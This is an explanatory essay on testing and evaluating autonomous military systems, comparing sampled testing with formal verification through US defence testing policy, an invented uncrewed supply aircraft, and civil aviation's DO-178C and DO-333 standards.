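# Test and evaluation of autonomous systems: how formal verification fits beside sampled testing

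## What sampled testing and formal proof each establish

Test and evaluation determines whether a machine meets its requirements and does what its users need. Testers run the machine, or a simulation of it, and report the results to the people who decide whether to change it, buy it or put it into service. In most aircraft, ships and vehicles so far, a person at the controls has made the moment-to-moment decisions, but an autonomous system senses, decides and acts in the physical world without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis and undersea vehicles that survey the seabed out of radio contact.

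The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as one means of getting the task done. Programmers can write every rule of an autonomous vehicle by hand, but many such vehicles now also contain a learned component, usually a neural network. Developers train the network by showing it many examples and correcting its wrong answers, instead of designing a procedure, as the department's companion *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains. A network that recognises objects in camera images may hold hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, and engineers generally can't tell what those numbers mean by reading them. If a network meant to spot stop signs has instead learned to react to a certain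 shade of red, inspecting its numbers would probably not reveal it.

### Why removing the operator adds to the testing

The specification for an ordinary truck need not mention flooded roads, because the driver will stop at one. For a driverless truck, somebody has to write that requirement, build the part that recognises standing water and judges its depth, and check that it works at night with mud on the camera. The Department of Defense points out that military plans for using equipment have the same gaps, because planners leave many assumptions unstated and rely on human readers to fill them in. Operators also spend years learning to avoid the dangers of their machines, and they provide an independent layer of protection when a machine behaves dangerously. Removing them "shifts tremendous safety responsibility from the user to the designer, developer, and tester".

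Engineers use developmental testing during design and construction to find faults and check that the system meets its technical requirements. It starts with single components and simulations and moves on to live trials on a closed track, where the test team plans and controls everything the machine encounters.

In operational testing, typical users use the system in realistic conditions, such as a field exercise, and evaluators judge whether it is effective and suitable for its mission. A vehicle can pass every developmental test and still do badly here, for example because soldiers wearing gloves cannot work its screen.

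### How the number of cases grows

Developmental and operational testing both rely mainly on sampled testing. Testers run the system, live or in simulation, in a limited number of cases and infer how it behaves in the rest. There can be far too many cases to test them all. Suppose a machine's surroundings vary in 10 ways, each with two possible states, such as dark or light, wet or dry, and another vehicle present or absent. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so 10 conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a test team could try them all. Thirty conditions give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824, which would take a little over 2,000 years to test at one trial a minute, day and night.

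Simulation lets testers run many more cases. A computer that ran 1,000 trials a second would get through the billion in about 12 days, but ten more conditions would multiply the work by 1,024 again and take nearly 35 years. Real conditions such as wind, visibility and the angle of the sun also vary by degree, and timing matters too. The Department of Defense counts weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly units among the factors, and thinks the total could easily run from billions to trillions of combinations. Fast simulation can reach numbers of that order, but only through simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy. The most accurate trials, operational tests, are too slow and expensive to cover many circumstances. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the US government, concludes that the normal sequence of tests cannot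 possibly cover every decision an autonomous system could face.

Test results are a better guide to untried cases when similar cases behave alike. Engineers who have loaded a steel beam with 8 tonnes and then with 10 can predict with some confidence how it will behave at 9. They can't assume the same of software, because one changed digit can send a program down a different path. Learned components are also sensitive to small changes in input, which the Department of Defense lists among the reasons test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests.

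### What testing can and cannot show

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) illustrates the limits of sampled testing with a part far simpler than any vehicle, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, about 18 million billion, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could say in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Testing a sample could not establish that, because it might miss whole classes of critical cases.

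Dijkstra's best-known remark is that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" It appears in his notes of August 1969 and in *Structured programming*, a working paper from the same month.

Finding a bug is valuable because one failure refutes the claim that a system always behaves correctly, just as a single counterexample refutes a conjecture in mathematics. Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) draws that comparison and criticizes programmers who excuse a failure as a very special case. His claim that testing can never show the absence of bugs has exceptions, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* sets out. Testers can try every possible input when there are few enough, and a correct answer rules out a bug for the input that produced it. The multiplier's inputs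 were also finite, but there were too many to test them all.

Dijkstra was asking for correctness in every case, but users of a vehicle often ask only that it fail rarely. If testers pick trials at random from the same mix of conditions that the system will meet in service, they can estimate its failure probability, the chance that it fails on one randomly drawn use. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of trials and hardly at all on the number of possible cases, much as a pollster needs no bigger sample for a big country than for a small one. Dijkstra's verdict on random sampling, "hopelessly inadequate", is therefore too harsh for claims about failure rates. But the estimate may not hold if conditions in service differ from those in the trials. A failure rate from summer trials is a poor guide to winter, and an enemy who discovers an untried condition in which the system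 fails will create that condition on purpose.

### What a proof covers

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a sealed box. Formal verification does this reasoning mathematically, usually with software to do or check the steps. A formal specification states a requirement in a logical language precise enough for a machine to check, and a model describes the system mathematically. The result is either a proof that the model has the required property in every case the model allows, or a counterexample, which is a specific case in which it does not.

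Two instructions from a division routine in Dijkstra's notes show how formal proof differs from sampling. The routine holds two numbers, r and d, with 0 ≤ r < d. It halves d, then subtracts the new d from r if the new d is no greater than r. The specification is that 0 ≤ r < d holds again afterwards. The model is the pair of instructions, with exact arithmetic.

The proof covers infinitely many pairs of r and d with two cases. At the start, r is less than the old d, which is twice the new one, so after the halving 0 ≤ r < 2d. If d is greater than r, the routine leaves r unchanged, and r < d already holds. Otherwise d ≤ r < 2d, and the routine subtracts d from r, which makes r at least 0 and less than d.

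Suppose now that a programmer had typed "less than r" where the routine needs "no greater than r". The argument fails at the point where the new d exactly equals r, and that point supplies a counterexample: start with r = 3 and d = 6. Halving makes d equal to 3, the routine does not subtract, and r is no longer less than d. A tester who set d to 1,000,000 and tried whole numbers for r at random would find the fault at a single value, 500,000. A thousand different trials would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. (A tester who had read the code would go straight to that value, which rather supports Dijkstra's advice about looking inside.)

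Even the correct version can fail on a real machine. Suppose r = 6 and d = 7, and the computer rounds halves down. Halving d gives 3, and subtracting 3 from r leaves 3, so r is no longer less than d. The proof is valid, but it assumes exact halving, which this computer does not do. The full routine avoids this error because it only halves numbers it has previously doubled, but the same objection can apply to other proofs. Dijkstra's general answer was to state at the start which properties the proof needs from the machine. Such a statement is a proof assumption.

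A proof about a vehicle depends on assumptions about the physical world, such as that the brakes deliver at least a certain force, the position sensor errs by no more than a certain number of metres, and the wind stays below a certain speed. These assumptions cannot be confirmed mathematically, so someone has to check them by measurement, for example by measuring the force of the brakes.

A formal proof covers combinations of elements that nobody had thought of, but only if every element is in the model. If the model contains no ice, the proof doesn't cover icy roads. A Department of Defense guidebook therefore claims too much when it lists consistent behaviour "even in complex and unforeseen situations" among the benefits of formal verification. It is more careful about the method's limits, noting that formal verification may not suit behaviour that involves complex interactions with the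 physical world, and that very large systems can require too much computation.

The specification can also be wrong. In one of the guidebook's examples, a robot arm must not contact objects and must grasp the tool. No arm can satisfy both requirements, and trying to state them formally ought to expose the conflict early. A requirement that is consistent but mistaken is harder to catch, because a proof that a vehicle always stays inside a boundary can be valid even if the boundary is wrong.

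### An invented supply aircraft

The example here is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries medical supplies and batteries to soldiers in the field. The aircraft and its numbers are invented. Its rotors let it hover and land vertically. A soldier loads it and enters a destination, and it flies there without a remote pilot. A learned planner chooses the route, and a neural network chooses the landing site from camera images. A simple run-time monitor watches the aircraft in use and hands control to a safe fallback when the aircraft is about to break a limit. The aircraft has three requirements.

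- R1: The aircraft never leaves a fenced area. (The fence is a line on its map, not a physical barrier.) The planner heads towards the fence in at most 1 flight in 1,000, and the monitor stops the aircraft there.
- R2: The neural network picks an obstructed landing site in at most 1 landing in 100.
- R3: The aircraft delivers supplies usefully under jamming, which is hostile radio interference, and in bad weather, with ordinary soldiers as its users.

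R1 contains the word "never", which no number of uneventful flights can establish. R2 allows some failures but limits how often they happen, so the testers need to agree on what counts as an obstruction and then test a fair sample of landing sites. A wall clearly counts, but tall grass is harder to classify. R3 is difficult because of the word "usefully". A parcel that arrives undamaged two hours after the medic needed it may satisfy every technical requirement in the contract, and only the people who were waiting for it can judge how useful it was.

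## Organise developmental and operational testing

Several organisations test a military machine before soldiers rely on it, and they want different things from the results. The company that builds the supply aircraft wants to sell it, the officer who manages the purchase wants to stay on budget and on schedule, and the soldiers want their parcels delivered. Well-organised testing gets bad results to someone who has no reason to hide them, early enough to act on them. The United States publishes detailed rules for doing this, so its system is a convenient example.

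### Who tests and who oversees

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes who does each kind of testing. Companies and the government share developmental testing, but only the government runs operational testing. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force have their own test organisations, which plan and carry out the trials, and each service divides the work among them in its own way. The programme manager who runs the purchase of each system may also have developmental testers on staff.

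At the Pentagon, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees the services' developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees their operational testing. The director advises the Secretary of Defense and reports independently on the tests. By law, the director must approve the operational test plans of every major programme. The test evidence goes to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme moves to its next stage.

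Testers become more independent along this chain. Company engineers test their own work. Developmental testers on the programme's staff work for a manager who needs the programme to succeed. Operational testers answer to neither the company nor that manager, but they belong to the service that wants the aircraft. Only the Pentagon offices are independent of the service.

### From the test strategy to the operational test

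The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is an instruction that binds all the services. It requires test planning to start alongside purchase planning, so that testers can influence the requirements and the contract. An integrated test team writes the test strategy, often called a test and evaluation master plan. The strategy must identify the type and amount of data needed for each decision. For the supply aircraft, the decision to begin production might require data from 200 flights at the fence to check that the monitor stops the aircraft (R1).

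Starting early matters more for an autonomous system because the company has to design it for testing. Testers can examine the landing network's inputs and the routes the planner rejected only if the aircraft records both, and adding a recorder after the contract is signed will cost more. The plan must also leave time and money for repairing faults and testing the repairs, because otherwise everyone is under pressure to find nothing wrong.

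The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering approves the developmental part of the strategy for some of the largest programmes and advises the decision authority on others. A small supply aircraft might cost too little to count as a major programme, in which case the test director would oversee its operational testing only if the director chose to add it to the oversight list.

The company's engineers test first. They run the motors on a bench, try the planner in simulation and then fly complete aircraft, mainly to find out what to redesign. They know the machine better than anyone else, but government testers still need to examine their data.

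Government developmental testing overlaps with the company's and informs the decision to begin production or make a first deployment. A government team would repeatedly fly the aircraft at the fence and try the landing network on a large sample of sites (R2). GAO finds that programmes regularly start with optimistic assumptions about how their systems will perform in tests. When the tests expose faults, costs rise and dates slip, and programme staff cite those discoveries as a cause of delay. GAO compares testing to the canary in the coal mine, which is fair because most of these faults were in the design before anyone tested it.

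Integrated testing lets one trial serve both developmental and operational testers. Before they collect shared data, the operational testers must design their own final test, name the earlier trials that might count towards it and set criteria for accepting the results. If a company engineer enters the destination for a developmental flight, the flight can count as evidence about battery life, but not about whether a tired soldier can work the screen. If the company later retrains the landing network, the testers must reconsider the landings they had accepted, but the battery figures probably remain valid.

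After the shared trials and a readiness review, the service's operational test agency runs a dedicated test to answer questions the trials left open. The agency must use aircraft that represent the production model, and traditionally takes them from a small first production run. Trained operators use them in the full range of natural conditions, including extremes, and against the threats that the service expects during the aircraft's life. For R3, the agency might give a dozen aircraft to an infantry unit for a three-week exercise, jam the aircraft's radio and satellite signals, and ask the medics which deliveries arrived in time to be useful. The evaluators also judge whether the system would survive an attack. Their findings inform the decision to start full-rate production.

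A serious fault found this late is expensive to fix because the company already has a production line. The department gives this as a reason for adding realistic conditions to earlier trials, when redesign is still affordable. Testing continues after the service accepts the aircraft because its software, threats and missions can all change.

### Testing as a continuum

That sequence suits a machine that changes little between tests. Developers may update an autonomous system's software weekly or even daily. If operational testers took six weeks to fly the supply aircraft and four more to write their report, they would be reporting on software ten versions old, even with only weekly updates.

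In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense asks testers to treat developmental testing as a continuum rather than a series of separate events. Testers start with the first prototypes and continue after the system enters service. They test whenever the system changes, and they supply information for each design decision as well as for the few formal reviews. Engineers and testers keep their results in shared digital stores and classify the data by trial conditions and intended use, with less regard than before for who collected it.

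This makes more data usable, but it still matters whether whoever collected the data has something to sell. A company might report 500 successful landings and leave out 20 flights that it called off because of gusts. Operational testers who accept the 500 landings need to know about the 20 called-off flights, and they can ask when they apply the formal criteria for accepting earlier results. The department acknowledges a related conflict between speed and quality, because testers have to report fast enough to influence the next version without making their conclusions less credible.

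The guidebook is advice that programme managers can ignore. GAO examined the binding policies and found some support for early, repeated testing in those for software and urgent purchases. It found little in those for major programmes or the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. These two routes account for most of what the department spends on buying weapon systems.

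### Testing the decision loop

An autonomous system has no driver or pilot, so testers have to test its decision-making too. The Department of Defense recommends that testers follow the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which began as a description of military decision-making. When the supply aircraft lands, the loop runs as follows.

1. Observe: the camera and the position sensor turn light and radio signals into data. Testers check noise, calibration and what the aircraft does if a sensor fails.
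2. Orient: the software compares the data with its map and its training, and concludes that a grey patch is flat ground. Testers find out how far that conclusion depends on the settings the aircraft started with.
3. Decide: the aircraft chooses between landing there and flying on. Testers set its goals against each other, for example with a low battery and a poor landing site.
4. Act: the rotors bring the aircraft down. Testers measure where it lands and how hard.

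Testing each stage separately isn't enough, because a fault in one can grow as it passes through the others. Suppose the camera's images arrive half a second late while the aircraft approaches at 10 metres a second. The network correctly identifies a clear site, the software chooses it and the rotors respond as they should. But the aircraft has moved 5 metres since the camera took the picture, so it may miss the site if nothing corrects for the delay. Tests that feed stored pictures to the network would not reveal this fault.

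The orient and decide stages take place entirely in software, so testers can run them quickly against a simulated world. The observe and act stages involve the physical world, so testers eventually need real sensors, mud and wind to check them. If a soldier watches the flight remotely, the loop also includes that soldier's training and any delay on the screen.

### Keeping some test data from the developers

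A learned component also raises the question of which data each side may see. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, as well as live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are. The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

- Developers use training data to train the model. Nobody may use these data to evaluate its operational performance.
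- Validation data come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to check how well the model is learning and to adjust settings that training leaves alone, such as the size of the network.
- Test data show what the model can and cannot do once training has finished. Developers and testers share them so that both measure the model in the same way.
- Independent test data stay with the testers. They have no item in common with the other three sets. They must represent operational use, include kinds of example that the model has not met before, and allow for faulty inputs.

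A calculation shows why testers need the last set when they already have the third. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the landing network, and each picks an obstructed site 2 times in 100, twice the rate that R2 allows. They try all 20 on the same 500 sites. A typical version fails about 10 times, but the number varies by chance, and any one version has about a 6.5% chance of failing 5 times or fewer. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one version does this is 1 − 0.935²⁰, or about 74%. The developers would naturally choose that version and could honestly report that it failed on no more than 1 site in 100, but on 500 new sites it would fail about 10 times.

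A test set can satisfy the ban on common items and still closely resemble the developers' data. Two pictures of the same field taken a second apart count as different items, so testers should collect their pictures in different places and on different days from the developers. A withheld set also becomes less independent with use, because each time the testers report a score and the developers adjust the network in response, the developers learn a little about what the set contains. The department wants the independent set to grow over time to cover more of the operational conditions, and adding fresh examples would also slow this loss of independence.

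Testers must then evaluate the trained model inside the complete system. Developers often compress a network to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one that passed testing. Training also involves chance, so retraining on the same data can produce a different network, and testers can't assume the old test results apply to it.

The December 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, because the department considers the test procedures for it the most mature. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The department says it will add both when test procedures for them mature. The manual covers the landing network if the network learned from pictures that people had marked as clear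 or obstructed. It would not cover the route planner if the planner learned by flying millions of simulated deliveries and collecting rewards for fast ones. The planner's testers would still have the general instruction to follow, but no procedures written for reinforcement learning.

### Additional rules for weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, adds rules for autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials must review and approve them before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment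 for the second.

The directive also requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour. They must check that changes made after the first operational test have not weakened critical safety features. If a change affects how the weapon switches between its operating states, the test director may order a new operational test of the whole system. The supply aircraft carries no weapon, so these rules don't bind its programme, but the Department of Defense recommends applying the same principles to every autonomous system.

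CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. Congress may also legislate. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

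NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This seems to conflict with the directive's definition, unless switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop. The statement also doesn't address Gallego's question about testing. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known.

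The United Kingdom's standard for military AI is "appropriate human oversight", set out in the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 of November 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Related British doctrine calls for meaningful human control, through human involvement that suits the context. The American debate is about human judgement over the use of force. Testers in both countries can't measure "appropriate" or "meaningful" directly, so they first have to agree on something they can measure, such as how often an operator notices a wrong target in time to stop the attack.

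### Cuts to the test director's office

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test director to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut civilian staff. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Speed is another argument for change. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. GAO also criticises traditional testing for reacting to problems late and doing little to speed up delivery, but its remedy is to involve testers earlier.

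GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) described the effects of the cuts. The office had lost its senior deputy directors and many of the action officers, who each follow particular programmes, though it had gained a technical director and a team for space and strategic warfare. Some processes had become simpler. But the office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, and the remaining officers told GAO that they had taken on more of them, or ones in fields they did not know. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office relies on a data store that IDA manages, and GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the department needs its own.

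The officers believe that troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, since their own office lost the staff. But undocumented shortcomings are hard to count, and the people who used to document them are well placed to notice when they go unrecorded.

The officers also worry that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. The Army could buy the supply aircraft this way, and if the test director's office had no staff available, perhaps nobody outside the Army would check the aircraft's operational testing. GAO has asked Congress to consider explicitly requiring the office to oversee middle-tier programmes.

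Terrill reported in August 2026 that the office had also removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that openness about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions. Published reports let outside engineers question a test's conditions or notice that a fault has recurred a year later.

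In November 2025 Hegseth ordered broader changes to the way the department buys weapons, including less test oversight, simpler test requirements and more modern test facilities. The following month, GAO published 13 recommendations on test policy. It wanted the department and the services to involve testers in planning each purchase, test in repeated cycles with digital twins (computer models that track a particular machine) and ask users for their views throughout. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but GAO stands by all 13. GAO did not assess whether the November order would help, because it had sent the department its draft several months before the order.

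In July 2026, Hegseth also ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A single manager may well speed up buying, but the manager's programmes will still need testers, and GAO's recommendations would have them start earlier and stay longer on each programme. To follow that work closely, the remaining officers in the test director's office will need more time for each programme, though many already have more programmes than before.

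## Place formal verification in the test programme

If proofs could replace some trials, the Pentagon's remaining testers would have less work. R1, the rule that the supply aircraft never leaves its fenced area, is the obvious candidate for such a proof. Government testers might plan 200 flights at the fence, and a proof that the monitor's program always orders a stop in time could make many of them unnecessary. Whether anyone may cancel those flights depends on the rules for approving the aircraft. The US Department of Defense accepts proofs as evidence alongside test results, but its guidance on formal verification has no rule for how many tests a proof can replace. Civil aviation has a procedure for replacing particular tests with proofs under certain conditions.

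### Proof in the autonomy guidebook

The Department of Defense's 2025 autonomy guidebook spends three pages on formal verification, in a chapter on test strategy that also covers stand-in aircraft and simulated enemies. The department wants proofs to be used "along with T&E results, as part of a larger assurance case argument". An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For R1, the evidence might be the proof about the monitor's program, measurements of the aircraft's stopping distance and the records of flights at the fence.

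The department expects a proof to complement traditional tests by examining behaviour more exhaustively and revealing problems that the test cases miss, which is a reason to do both. A programme that wants to cancel some of its fence flights would have to agree with its testers on how many when they write the test strategy.

Formal verification requires expensive specialists and tools, which the programme has to pay for before it has anything to fly. The department expects savings later, because a fault in a design is cheaper to fix than a fault in a finished aircraft, but it gives no figures for the costs or the savings. According to the slides for *Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems in a Model Based Engineering Context* (Nolan, Fifarek and Hoffman, 2016), developers introduce 70% of software faults in the earliest stages, such as writing requirements, but find only 3.5% of all faults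 there. They find about a fifth in the last stages, when removing a fault costs 300 to 1,000 times as much. The sources for these numbers date from 1981 to 2004, so the multiples are a rough guide at best.

Formal verification can't guarantee complete requirements, although the department's guidebook lists "complete, consistent, and unambiguous" requirements among the benefits. Translating a requirement into logic exposes ambiguities and conflicts, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of. If nobody asked what the monitor should do when its position sensor fails, engineers could prove every written requirement without considering that case. Moy and Ledinot (2013), who describe the use of proof on aircraft software in *Testing or Formal Verification*, acknowledge that formal methods can't detect all missing requirements.

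### What testers need to know

In its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense lists formal methods among four new approaches to testing and considers who would use them. If the company has proved something about the monitor, government testers need to be familiar enough with the method to judge whether the company applied it properly. To do the proofs themselves, testers need expertise and must be able to obtain and install the tools. These skills are separate from knowledge of AI, so an office with experts in neural networks may still have nobody who can check a proof.

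Formal methods are repeatable, unlike a flight, whose wind conditions can't be reproduced exactly. A tester who has the skills can therefore examine how the company applied the method and whether its conclusion follows.

The department gives five examples of formal methods.

- Static analysis looks for errors in a program without running it, such as undefined variables or code that no input can reach. Most modern compilers do some of this, and many defence projects already use separate tools for it.
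- Model checking applies formal methods to a model of one aspect of the system, for example to find out whether several programs running at once will work together correctly.
- Deductive verification reasons from axioms about what each instruction in a programming language does.
- Proof assistants are programs that carry out some or all of the steps of a proof, which is slow and error-prone work by hand.
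- Model-based testing generates test cases automatically from a formal description of the inputs, the outputs and the relation between them.

The last of these still runs the system in a limited number of cases. The department also counts statistical tools that measure bias in a dataset as formal, although it accepts that their results are probabilistic. "Formal methods" in a test report could therefore mean a proof about every case or a well-organised sample. Anyone who wants to cancel tests because a report cites formal methods has to check which of the two it means.

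### Why proof does not follow a learned component through its life

Engineers specify, design, code and test ordinary software, and they can use formal methods at every step if they have specified the properties they want. This doesn't work for a learned component. Before training, the landing network has no behaviour worth verifying. After training, how it treats tall grass may depend more on its training images than on the training program. The Department of Defense concludes that the traditional idea of applying formal methods throughout the life cycle is "meaningless" here.

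Repeatability is also a problem. If the company took its training pictures from websites that have since closed, nobody can recreate the dataset and repeat the same steps.

Formal methods do work on the ordinary programs around the network. Engineers can prove that the program preparing the pictures outputs them in the format the next program expects. They can also check that the training program connects the network's layers properly and never gets stuck. These checks are useful, but a network trained by a correct program can still mistake a wall for a shadow.

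If engineers can identify outputs that would put the system in a hazardous state, they can use some tools to try to prove that the trained network never produces them. The guidebook's example is Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. Most such proofs assume exact arithmetic, but many networks use low-precision numbers, so rounding errors not covered by the proofs can build up.

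R2 presents a more basic difficulty. The output "clear" is dangerous only when something is blocking the site. To prove that the network never labels a blocked site "clear", engineers would need a mathematical description of every possible picture of a blocked site. They could then use that description to identify blocked sites, and would have little need for the network.

### Operational testing without proof

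Operational testers have no instruction to use formal verification. The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 does not mention formal verification, formal methods or model checking. It does use the word "verification", but for an AI model in its operational setting this means running operational test cases.

The manual opens by calling for tests based on the latest science, and gives three examples. Differential testing compares the outputs of similar programs and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. For example, two versions of the route planner might choose different routes to the same destination. Combinatorial testing systematically covers the ways conditions can interact, such as darkness together with rain. Fuzz testing feeds the software random and unexpected inputs, such as a destination with letters in place of numbers. In all three, testers run the software and examine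 its output.

This is the right approach for some questions. R3 is about whether medics receive useful deliveries, and no theorem about a program will settle that. But the same testers also evaluate safety, and they could use a proof about the monitor to identify which assumptions to examine. If the proof depends on the wind staying below a certain speed, they could find out how often the wind exceeds that speed where the soldiers will use the aircraft.

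Operational testers could still receive a proof indirectly. The manual requires them to use all relevant data from earlier testing, and to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give access to the developer's safety and software assurance documents. Those documents could include the company's proof. The integrated test team must include experts in AI or autonomy, learning models and data, but the manual doesn't require anyone who understands proofs.

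### Cumulative evidence and limited licences

The Pentagon had more ambitious plans for using formal proof a decade ago. The Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by a research group on testing autonomy, argued that doing little verification during design makes the final tests harder. The group wanted requirements written mathematically where possible, and designs that came with proofs about safety, reliability and performance. It expected these proofs to reduce the burden of testing.

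The group also wanted testers to record their results in standard formats from early research onwards, so that later testers could reuse them. The last developmental and operational tests would then become "a final verification of the complete body of evidence", and most of the testing would take place before the finished system reached the range. For R1, the company might prove that the monitor stops the aircraft in time if the position error and the stopping distance stay within stated limits. Component testers would measure both early on, and the final testers would fly at the fence mainly to check whether the earlier evidence held for the whole aircraft.

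This works only if the records survive and later testers can interpret them. The group described effective methods for recording and reusing test results as an "elusive" problem. Its document was also a plan for research spending and did not authorise testers to omit anything.

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) at the Institute for Defense Analyses took up the idea of accumulating evidence. They proposed that an authority should license autonomous systems much as a state licenses drivers. Each licence would cover specified missions, surroundings and ways of operating. A reconnaissance aircraft might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground. Later it could be licensed for stronger winds or for ground with obstacles, but not for both together. It could be licensed for general use only after that.

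The evidence for a licence would include formal methods used in the design, test results, comparisons of actual with ideal behaviour, earlier certification of related claims and the system's record in similar conditions. How much each item counts would depend on the system, its missions and how much assurance the authority needs. This flexibility suits the supply aircraft, because the authority could rely heavily on proof for the fence monitor and on sampled tests for the landing network.

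The main drawback is that the system's architecture becomes harder to change. Developers have to commit to formal methods when they choose the architecture, and a later change to it can invalidate arguments that depend on the proofs. Tate and colleagues call this a "double effort", because engineers have to make the change and then license the system again. They also warn that proof and testing can place conflicting demands on an architecture, so developers need to balance the two early.

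James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki argue more strongly for proof in their appendix to the companion volume from Tate and colleagues. They see the question as where to apply formal methods to autonomy, since testing alone can't explore the decisions of such complex systems. They concede that some systems have too many possible states to analyse in a reasonable time, and that current techniques may not be enough for the most complex ones. Their survey also includes statistical model checking, which despite its name is a form of sampled testing. It simulates a system many times and estimates the probability that a formally stated property holds.

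Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, were more cautious two years later. They found fairly tight limits on the size of system that formal methods could handle, noted that these methods couldn't verify some desirable properties, and warned that any change to a system could invalidate its proofs. They listed how to combine proof with empirical testing as an open research question, and the 2025 autonomy guidebook's pages on formal verification still don't explain how to do this.

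Haugh and colleagues suggested that a proof could reduce the number of conditions that testers have to vary. If a proof showed that five of 30 two-state conditions can't affect the monitor's decision to stop, the number of combinations would fall 32-fold, from about a billion to about 34 million. That is still too many sorties to fly, so testers would still need a sample.

### Civil aviation lets a proof replace some tests

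Airliner makers generally have their software approved under DO-178C, a standard published in late 2011 and shared by the United States and Europe. It sets objectives for each stage of development. Engineers start with high-level requirements for the whole program, derive low-level requirements for its individual functions, and write source code to meet them. A compiler then translates the source code into executable object code, which the aircraft's computer runs.

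Under the previous version, DO-178B, companies showed by testing that the object code met its requirements. Moy and Ledinot report that, since that version appeared in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. But projects could spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, and software was becoming more complex. The revised standard therefore came with a supplement, DO-333, that allows companies to use formal methods for a few objectives or to make them "the primary source of evidence" for many.

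Companies that test their software have to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. A proof doesn't run the code, so a company that replaces a test with a proof needs another way to decide when it has verified enough. DO-333 has four substitutes for structural coverage, which a function in the fence monitor can illustrate. The function takes the aircraft's speed and its distance from the fence, and returns "stop" or "carry on".

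1. The proof must cover each requirement completely, which here means every combination of speed and distance. Engineers must also know and justify every assumption, such as the range of speeds that the sensor can report.
2. The set of requirements must be complete. Suppose it demands "stop" when the fence is nearer than the stopping distance and "carry on" when it is farther away. Nobody has specified what happens when the two are equal, and this check exposes the gap.
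3. The code must contain no unintended flow of data. If the answer also depends on the battery level, the engineers must either add a requirement that explains why or remove the dependence.
4. The program must contain no code that serves no requirement. People look for this by reviewing the program. DO-333 excludes formal analysis here because any practical tool for the job would miss some cases.

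### The conditions on a proof

*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) set out the conditions when the supplement was still a draft. The method must be sound, meaning it never declares a property true when the property may be false. A sound tool can still raise false alarms, which waste engineers' time but don't put an unsafe program on an aircraft.

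The formal specification must also be at least as strict as the requirement in ordinary language. If the engineers specified a fence ten metres outside the real one, their proof would not rule out flights that R1 forbids. Somebody has to compare the two versions, which is difficult when the logical formula looks nothing like the original sentence.

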